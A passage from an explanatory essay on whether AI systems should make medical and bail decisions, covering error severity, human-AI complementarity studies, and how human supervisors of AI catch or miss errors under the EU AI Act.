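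Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose each judge hears 100 cases, and the lenient judge releases 90 people, 15 of whom fail to appear. Because all 90 were free, their outcomes are known. The algorithm then "jails" the ten it rates riskiest, six of whom are among the 15 who failed to appear. That leaves 80 people released and nine failures. If the strict judge also releases 80 people and 12 fail to appear, the algorithm has chosen better, and the comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done.

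The algorithm did better than the stricter judges in the study's version of this test, which suggests that the extra information judges had in court did not make up for their mistakes. But the test covers only the choice of whom to jail among people a lenient judge had released. The headline figures of 24.7 and 41.9 percent come from simulations in which the algorithm also releases people judges had jailed, so they rest partly on estimates of what those people would have done. Hospital records have a similar gap, because a child who was never tested for an infection has no test result.

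Tests of diagnosis have a different weakness in that they use published cases, which journals choose because they are unusual and their doctors eventually found the answer. Such cases cannot show how often a system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. The text also contains what a doctor thought worth recording, so neither the software nor the physicians in the experiment had to notice that the patient looked grey. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish what happens to patients. The company has arranged a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to find out.

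Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already given an OpenAI model actual emergency cases and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage (the first assessment of urgency) and hospital admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of cases and physicians in 55 percent. This gap is much narrower than the one Microsoft found, possibly because the cases were more ordinary. The model, o1, also dates from 2024, and newer models are more capable.

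Doctors who have commented on this research disagree about how useful AI is in the early stage of care. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, describes the models as especially promising for second opinions when information is limited, but advises using them only alongside doctors until they have been tested in prospective trials. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, says he thinks human clinicians are still better at real triage. He is discussing AI that patients consult directly, which may explain much of the disagreement. A triage nurse's note is short, but the nurse has chosen what to include, while a frightened patient typing into a phone may leave out the most important symptom.

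Conditions can also change after a model is tested. If a court starts sending text messages to remind defendants of their hearings, more of them will turn up, and a model trained on older records will overstate defendants' risk of missing a hearing. New laboratory equipment can shift the results that a sepsis model depends on. People can also fail to adapt, but a doctor who hears about the new equipment can allow for it the same day.

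The third premise could still be satisfied. A hospital can run a system for several months without showing staff its predictions, then compare them with what happened. This tests the system on the hospital's own patients and incomplete notes, but it doesn't test what would have happened if staff had acted on the predictions. Operators of driverless taxis can go further and count crashes on the streets where the cars drive.

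### When fewer errors do more harm

The fourth premise is false whenever errors differ enough in severity. Suppose that people and an AI system each decide 1,000 cases. People make ten errors, one of them severe. The AI makes five errors, three of them severe. If a severe error costs 100 and any other error costs 1, the totals are:

| | Severe errors | Other errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
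| People | 1 | 9 | 100 + 9 = 109 |
| AI | 3 | 2 | 300 + 2 = 302 |

The AI makes half as many errors as people but does almost three times as much harm, because more of its errors are severe. Suppose a severe error does *c* times as much harm as a minor one. People make one severe error and nine minor ones, for a total harm of *c* + 9, while the AI makes three severe errors and two minor ones, for a total of 3*c* + 2. The AI therefore does less harm only when *c* is below 3.5. Few doctors would set the ratio that low when comparing a missed case of sepsis with needless antibiotics.

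An advocate of the AI can accept the arithmetic and lower the system's threshold for raising an alarm. If that avoided two of the three severe errors and added five minor ones, the AI would be less accurate, making eight errors instead of five, but their total harm would fall to 107, slightly less than that of the people's errors. The advocate could then still conclude that the AI should decide, but the argument would rest on expected harm instead of accuracy.

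Severe errors are also rare, so it takes a large test to count them reliably. If people and the AI were equally prone to severe errors and a test found four, the AI would have made three or more of them about 31 percent of the time by chance. A test of 1,000 cases can therefore miss the difference that matters most or suggest one that does not exist. One alternative is to grade each answer by the harm it could cause, as the NOHARM study of AI medical advice did.

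### Compared with what?

Every objection so far applies to some extent to people, who also rely on flawed records and make severe mistakes. Diagnostic error is a major source of harm to patients, and Mullainathan's account of the courts is equally worrying. A hospital that demands proof of safety before using an AI system should therefore ask how often its present arrangement fails, counting harm to people who never reach a doctor.

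That harm can change which total is lower. In the example above, the people's total of 109 assumes that someone was available to decide all 1,000 cases. If two patients come to severe harm while waiting for an appointment, the total rises to 309, which is higher than the AI's 302 even with its original threshold. King and Nori make a similar case for medical AI when they point to growing demand for healthcare and costs that are rising unsustainably.

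The argument from accuracy is strongest where no doctor is available, as in a rural clinic at night. In a city hospital with a specialist on duty, waiting for a human decision adds little harm, so the AI has to make fewer errors than the specialist. The case for letting the same system decide can therefore be strong in the clinic and weak in the hospital. Whether a person should be answerable for the decision is a separate question.

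A third possible comparison is with a person working with the AI. Such a pair doesn't always do better than either would alone. In one of the studies in Meehl's book, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new college students, and those who knew a formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula itself.

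## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together make better decisions than either would alone. A doctor who takes an AI's advice can make better decisions than before and still fall short of this, if the AI alone would have done better. The counsellors in Meehl's book did not achieve complementarity, even if the formula helped them.

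The relevant standard depends on the available alternatives. If the law requires a judge to decide, the useful comparison is between the judge's decisions with and without the AI's advice. If a hospital could let the AI decide, keeping a doctor involved is justified only if the two together do better than either alone, or if there is some reason other than accuracy.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

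Suppose a doctor is right in 80 percent of yes-or-no decisions and an AI in 90 percent. When they agree, their answer stands. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the doctor decides which. The table shows the results for 100 cases if their errors are independent, so that both are wrong in two cases, and if both are wrong in six.

| | Independent errors | More shared errors |
|---|---|---|
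| Both right | 72 | 76 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 14 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 |
| Total disagreements | 26 | 18 |
| Disagreements the doctor must settle correctly to beat the AI | over 69% | over 78% |
| Highest accuracy the pair could reach | 98% | 94% |

The 69 percent comes from the AI's own record. A doctor who gave way in every disagreement would be right in 18 of the 26, and the pair would score exactly 90 percent. To beat the AI, the doctor has to do better than that by spotting some of the eight cases where the AI is wrong without overruling it in too many of the other 18. In general, if the doctor's error rate is *d*, the AI's is *m*, and both are wrong in a share *w* of cases, the doctor must settle more than this share of disagreements correctly:

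(*d* − *w*) / (*d* + *m* − 2*w*)

Improving on the doctor alone is much easier. If the doctor settled each disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin, the pair would be right in 85 percent of cases on average, five points better than the doctor and five points worse than the AI. A hospital that compares its doctors only with their own earlier record could therefore see a real improvement even if nobody can tell when the AI is wrong.

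### When both rely on the same evidence

A doctor and an AI tend to make the same mistakes if they look at the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this with a large pool of small clues about an unknown quantity, such as how ill a patient is. The person and the AI each average some of the clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, so all of the AI's clues are new to the person at λ = 0 and none are at λ = 1.

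People in the model make one mistake, called correlation neglect, in which they treat the AI's estimate as if it came from separate evidence and so count the shared clues twice. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. A positive finding from one of them means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. Positive findings from both, based on separate evidence, raise it to 83 percent. But if the AI had read the same scan in the same way as the doctor, the chance would still be 6.5 percent, and a doctor who treated the two findings as separate evidence would believe it was 83 percent.

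The model measures the quality of each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the precision of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- person with AI: 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Comparing the person's error with and without the AI gives the threshold at which assistance starts to help:

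τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H)

If the person already has less than half of the AI's clues, the right-hand side is negative and even a weak AI helps. Above half, a weak AI makes the person worse, because the double counting does more harm than the few new clues do good. For example, let τ₀ and τ_H both equal 1, and suppose the doctor already has two-thirds of the AI's clues. The expected errors are:

| AI's precision | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Best choice |
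|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | Doctor alone |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | Doctor with AI |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | AI alone |

Here, the doctor and the AI together do better than either alone only while the AI's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11. If the overlap in their evidence rose above three-quarters, they would not do so at any level of AI ability. These limits would not apply to a doctor who knew the overlap and allowed for it, since extra information can't hurt someone who weighs it correctly. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to recognise shared evidence, and training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

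The model is a theory about one bias, but doctors can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. Experiments are needed to show what people do with an AI's output.

### Experiments up to mid-2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

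The type of task made a difference. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did 0.19 better, although that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether the person or the AI was better alone made an even larger difference. The pair gained 0.46 when the person was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was better.

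In one experiment, people and an AI together did better than either alone at classifying birds, but not at spotting fake hotel reviews. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

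The answer people start from may also matter. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and people in that position probably start from their own answer. If the person is better than the AI, they already do as well as the better of the two alone, and every well-chosen switch to the AI's answer is a gain. But if the AI is better, the person has to abandon their own answer in most disagreements just to match it.

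Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average. But results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were students or paid online workers, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular hospital. The AI systems were also much weaker than today's. Stronger systems should help people more, but they also increase the number of tasks where the AI outperforms the person and the pair does worse than the AI alone.

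### Physicians with a chatbot

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) tested a much more capable model on more realistic medical work. They based 100 cases on real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Expert physicians rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much they would help or harm the patient. A management plan lost marks for including harmful actions and for leaving out useful ones, and severe errors counted 24 times as much as mild ones.

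In the randomised part of the study, from April 2026, 101 generalist physicians in the United States each wrote plans for six cases, two in each of three arms. In the first arm they could use internet searches and reference works but no AI. In the second they had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in the third they could use anything they liked, including AI. It was a crossover study, and physicians worked through the arms in varying order. They wrote 606 plans in total, 202 in each arm.

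The plans were better in both arms that allowed AI, but the physicians used the chatbot surprisingly little. They messaged it in 222 of the 404 cases where they could, sending an average of 1.8 messages in each, and 29 physicians never messaged it. Plans written with AI were better than those written without it by a wider margin than the randomised comparison showed, but some of that gap may reflect which physicians chose to use the chatbot, and on which cases. Sending more messages was not associated with a higher score.

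AI improved the physicians' scores, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone, so the study found no complementarity. The chat transcripts help explain why. Physicians often left out appropriate actions that the chatbot had suggested, and they included others that it had missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the merged plans would have outscored both their original plans and the advice the chatbot gave in those chats.

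Merging works here because a management plan can combine actions from two lists, such as a blood test from one and a follow-up visit from the other. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to admit a patient, can't be merged this way. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the AI systems' severe errors, so a longer list tended to score better. The expert ratings did not count the time and money patients would spend on the extra tests. The automatic grader also often marked an action as missing when a plan implied it but did not state it, which may have penalised physicians who write tersely. The merged score is a calculation, and no physician in the study achieved it.

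Despite the AI's higher scores, following its advice without review could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing.

### Court officials with a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official called a commissioner decides whether an arrested person can go home on a signature or must first deposit cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the commissioner a recommendation in a randomly selected half of these hearings. The recommendation was based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores people's risk from their age, charges and criminal record.

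The statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues have analysed the trial in several papers. One of these, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), used interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of the total. Decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when the commissioner had not seen it and in 75.5 percent when the commissioner had. Seeing the recommendation did not make the decisions significantly more accurate.

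Randomisation avoids part of the selective labels problem, because the share of people who would behave well if released on a signature should be the same in both halves of the trial. So if the PSA half has 10 fewer people per 1,000 who were released on a signature and behaved well, it must have 10 more per 1,000 who were given cash bail unnecessarily. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in false positives between the two halves without knowing the total in either.

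The researchers could only estimate a range for how the PSA would have done alone, but the range was narrow enough to show that it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts, was also too harsh. When the outcome was violent crime, the commissioner alone was the better choice if an unnecessary cash bail counted for at least 0.35 times as much as a missed offender. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured the PSA alone.

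*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report, also found no benefit from the PSA in the full trial. In the PSA half, 28 percent of cases involved a new crime before the case ended, compared with 27 percent in the other half, and days in jail did not differ significantly. The report gives two likely explanations. The scores hardly separated high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and the type of bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested. If the second explanation is right, even perfect predictions could have done little, because the bail decision rarely affected what people did.

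These results seem to conflict with those from New York, where Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm chose better than judges, but the two tools are very different. The New York algorithm was a machine-learning model trained on a very large set of records, whereas the PSA adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research and conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They add that judges may know relevant facts that the tools lack, but can also be swayed by irrelevant ones. Kleinberg and colleagues did not test what judges would do with their algorithm's advice, so we can't tell from their results whether a better tool would have helped in Wisconsin.

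### Dividing the cases

In all these studies, the person considered every case. The alternative is to give each case to the person or the AI, whichever is more likely to get it right. In a method called learning to defer, developers train a system to decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person.

Suppose an AI is right in 95 percent of 800 ordinary cases and 70 percent of 200 unusual ones, while a doctor is right in 80 percent of both. Alone, the AI gets 900 of the 1,000 right and the doctor gets 800. If the AI decides the ordinary cases and the doctor decides the unusual ones, they get 760 + 160 = 920 right. Although the doctor is less accurate than the AI overall, the two together do better than the AI alone as long as the doctor is more accurate on the cases the AI passes on.

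This depends on the system identifying the cases it is bad at, and on the doctor staying as accurate when nearly every case is a hard one. The AI also replaces the doctor's judgement in 800 cases and plays no part in the other 200. Few researchers have tested such arrangements with real people. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to rule out a loss. The gain would have been small in Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that showing the PSA only for the highest-risk people would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

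An AI can also narrow the options and leave the choice among them to a person. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people playing a game about containing a wildfire. At each turn, the AI scored every burning square a player could tackle and blocked those that scored too far below the highest-scoring one. The researchers tried different cut-offs to find the one that worked best. Players using the system did about 30 percent better than players on their own and just over 2 percent better than the AI alone.

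This is complementarity in a task where the AI was much better than people, the kind of task where Vaccaro and colleagues found an average loss. Players did not have to work out when to trust the AI, because it had already ruled out the moves it rated worst. But they could not choose a blocked move even if they knew it was right. A doctor would need some way to unblock a drug, and if doctors often overrode the AI, they could again face the problem of deciding when to trust it. Hospitals also can't try out different cut-offs on patients as freely as researchers can in a game.

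### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested a way of dividing work between AI and radiologists in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that system or to one in which AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

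*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Most of that reduction follows from the sorting rule, which sent about 90 percent of scans to a single reader, so 100 women needed roughly 110 readings instead of 200.

Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

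| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. But the result met the researchers' goal of showing that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 percent. Results also look good in a non-randomised German study of 463,094 women, which found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with a similar share of women called back for more tests, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

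MASAI is strong evidence that AI with one or two radiologists can match or beat two radiologists, with much less work. It does not establish complementarity, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. The AI both sorted the scans and marked them, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Scans that the AI scored above a set risk level went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this as better than conventional reading. Hiding the AI's result at first keeps it from influencing the radiologists, but both still have to read every scan.

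### Whether complementarity lasts as AI improves

As the AI improves, it becomes harder for a person to add anything. Suppose the AI in the first example improves from 90 to 99 percent while the doctor stays at 80 percent and their errors remain independent. The doctor would then have to settle over 96 percent of their disagreements correctly for the pair to beat the AI alone. The most the pair could gain over the AI would fall from 8 percentage points to 0.8, which is still eight patients in every 1,000.

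In the overlap model, complementarity lasts longer the more the person knows that the AI does not. With the doctor's precision at 1 and an overlap of two-thirds, the AI alone becomes the best choice once its precision passes 1.11. With an overlap of one-tenth, that threshold rises to about 5.7. Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone eventually becomes the best choice if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. The overlap can also change. A camera that lets the AI see the patient would give it clues that only the doctor had before. A doctor who talked to the family instead of rereading laboratory results would gather clues that the AI lacks.

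People may well get better or worse at using AI with practice, but most trials can't show whether they do. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. Doctors might learn where a system tends to fail, or they might develop automation bias and stop checking its output. They might also lose skills they would need if the system went down. The physicians in the NOHARM study saw only six cases each, too few to show any of these effects.

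A person's knowledge can still be useful when their judgement no longer improves the decision. In Meehl's book, for example, people who read social work files gave useful ratings but made poor predictions. Similarly, a nurse who notices that a child's skin is cold and mottled could enter this into a sepsis system that then makes the decision. The nurse and the system together might do better than either alone, but the AI would have replaced human judgement.

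The second opinion could also come from another AI. When Wu and colleagues had models review one another's medical advice, the results sometimes improved, provided a strong model did the final review. Review by another company's model beat self-review by an average of 2.6 percentage points, probably because different models make somewhat different mistakes. But all the models read the same written case, so none could detect anything the doctor had left out.

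## When human oversight is real control

A supervisor has real control over an AI system if they stop its wrong outputs much more often than its right ones, and do so before anyone comes to harm. Someone who rejects outputs at random doesn't improve the decisions, and neither does someone who notices every error but has no power to act.

### What a supervisor needs

For this kind of control, the supervisor needs information that does not come from the AI, enough time to use it, competence in the task, authority to refuse the AI's output, and confidence that refusing will not bring a penalty. On the children's ward, that means a doctor who can examine the child as well as read the sepsis score, has ten minutes to do so, knows what early sepsis looks like, can cancel the order the system has drafted, and won't get a reprimand for a reasonable override that turns out badly.

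If the doctor lacks only time, the order goes through unexamined. If the doctor lacks only authority, it goes through whatever the examination shows.

The EU AI Act covers some of these conditions. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

| What a supervisor needs | What Article 14 requires | What Article 14 leaves open |
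|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The supervisor can interpret the output and detect anomalies | Whether the supervisor sees any evidence besides the output |
| Time | Oversight is effective and suits the risk | How many cases one person may review |
| Competence | The supervisor can understand the system's abilities and limits, and stay aware of automation bias | Whether the supervisor could do the task without the system |
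| Authority to refuse | The supervisor can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system safely | Whether managers will accept the supervisor's decision |
| No penalty for refusing | Nothing | Whether overrides harm the supervisor's pay or career |

Many of the gaps exist because Article 14 mainly regulates providers, who design the system but don't decide how many doctors work the night shift. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose supervisors with competence, training and authority, according to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. Neither provision sets a maximum caseload or protects a supervisor who rejects an output. A court could decide that "effective" oversight requires enough time to review each case, since nobody can check a patient's file in five seconds, but the text does not say so explicitly.

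Article 14 also aims human oversight at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). The supervisor's job is therefore to catch errors that careful design and testing failed to prevent, and these are likely to be hard to notice.

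The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those are the uses where a false match could most easily deprive someone of their liberty. A second person also adds little if both people look only at the two photographs the system has paired.

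### Why supervisors miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. A doctor might give antibiotics because the system raised a false alarm, or send an ill child home because it raised none. The World Economic Forum opinion article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a review in which wrong advice from a machine increased people's incorrect decisions by about a quarter. If people working alone got 20 of 100 cases wrong, they would get 25 wrong with the bad advice. The article adds that experts are as susceptible as novices. Article 14 sensibly requires that supervisors can stay aware of the bias, but a doctor who knows about it may still have no other evidence to check the output against.

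People also stop paying attention when errors are rare. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can record numbers without noticing what they are.

More accurate AI makes the problem worse because reviewers see errors less often. A reviewer who checks 40 cases a day will see two errors a day if the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, but only one every 25 working days if it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. The more accurate system can still let fewer errors through. In 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of the weaker system's 50 errors misses 20, while a reviewer who has stopped looking misses the better system's single error. But in the second case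 the safety comes from the AI, so the hospital would be wrong to count the reviewer as a further safeguard.

Even an attentive reviewer can have too many cases to check properly. Someone who must approve 1,000 outputs in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has said that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to Hindi's *Green* (2025), a university news item. Checking can also interfere with the reviewer's own work. Bainbridge described an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

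### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge's main argument about factories and aircraft applies wherever people supervise machines. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest, including unusual faults, to people. The person who takes over therefore needs more skill than before but gets less practice. Physical skills and the ability to recall how a process behaves both fade without use.

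Taking over also requires knowing what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time for this and must act on very little information.

She thought the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of people who had once done the job by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. She proposed letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, training them on simulators. The most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because people would so rarely have to step in.

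Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was given decisions because human judgement isn't good enough. A person cannot repeat the computer's reasoning fast enough to check it, and if the two disagree, it is unclear which to believe. This argument is persuasive when the person and the computer have the same evidence. But a doctor with other evidence doesn't have to repeat a calculation to notice that the system has prescribed penicillin to a child with a penicillin allergy, or that the child looks much worse than the score implies.

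### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes medical skill comes from four centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to detect polyps, which are growths in the bowel. The system was on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth or cancer.

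| Colonoscopies | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points without AI has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made them less motivated and focused when they worked without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using such a system, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

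However, this was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so both the patients and the pace of work may have changed. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but a larger share were men, who have more. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not rule out other differences.

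The detection rate with the AI on, 25.3 percent, is also puzzling. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 points, so the rate here should have risen well above 28.4 percent if nothing else had changed. Either the doctors had become worse even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

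*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), later found no such evidence. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

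| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI's removal differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors may have improved because they had up to two more years of practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling may therefore be real but temporary. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI more than one that uses AI every day and expects doctors to cope when it fails.

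A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some doctors AI throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at different times. Comparing doctors who have just lost the AI with doctors who never had it would show how using it had affected their unaided skill.

### Why an override rate proves little

How often people override an AI doesn't show whether their oversight improves its decisions, though hospitals and regulators may be tempted to measure oversight this way. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong, and a reviewer overrides 20 of the decisions. Accuracy rises from 95 to 97 percent if the AI was wrong in all 20 cases, and falls to 93 percent if it was right in all 20.

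| Overrides | AI errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95.0% |
| 20, of which 15 are justified | 15 | 5 | 40 | 96.0% |
| 20, of which 1 is justified | 1 | 19 | 68 | 93.2% |

The override rate is 2 percent in the last two rows, but one reviewer improves the decisions and the other makes them worse. If a reviewer makes *n* overrides in *N* cases and *h* of the overrides are justified, accuracy changes by (2*h* − *n*) / *N*, so overrides raise accuracy only when more than half are justified.

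However, less accurate decisions aren't necessarily more harmful. Suppose each of the 20 overrides is a decision to treat a child whom the system would have left untreated, and missing a case of sepsis is 19 times as bad as treating a child needlessly. Then the one justified override in the last row prevents as much harm as the 19 unjustified ones cause.

Supervision can also be valuable when the override rate is low. The World Economic Forum article describes a study in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2 percent of more than 32,000 scans, and nearly nine in ten of those overrides were right. The radiologists caught hundreds of blood clots that the AI missed. But these figures don't measure how many of the AI's errors the radiologists also missed. In the example above, the better reviewer missed 35 of the 50 errors.

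### Testing supervisors with seeded errors

A better test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. The hospital takes old or invented cases whose right answers it knows, attaches wrong outputs to some and correct outputs to the rest, and mixes them with the day's work. It needs the cases with correct outputs because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

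If a reviewer catches 12 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 30 percent, and the hospital can use that rate to estimate how many real errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer also caught 15 real errors that month, the AI probably made about 50 in all (15 ÷ 0.3), and about 35 got through. The estimate is rough because, with only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 17 to 47 percent.

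The planted errors must also resemble the ones the AI makes. A reviewer may easily spot a dose a hundred times too high and still miss a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The method works much better for people who review scans or files than for doctors at the bedside, because testers can't add invented patients to a ward.

Bainbridge warned against a related idea, artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Planting few errors and telling the reviewer about each one immediately afterwards should limit this loss of trust. Reviewers who know about the test may concentrate harder. That helps if the hospital keeps testing them, but it would make a yearly test overstate how well they usually perform.

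### Can oversight rules make things worse?

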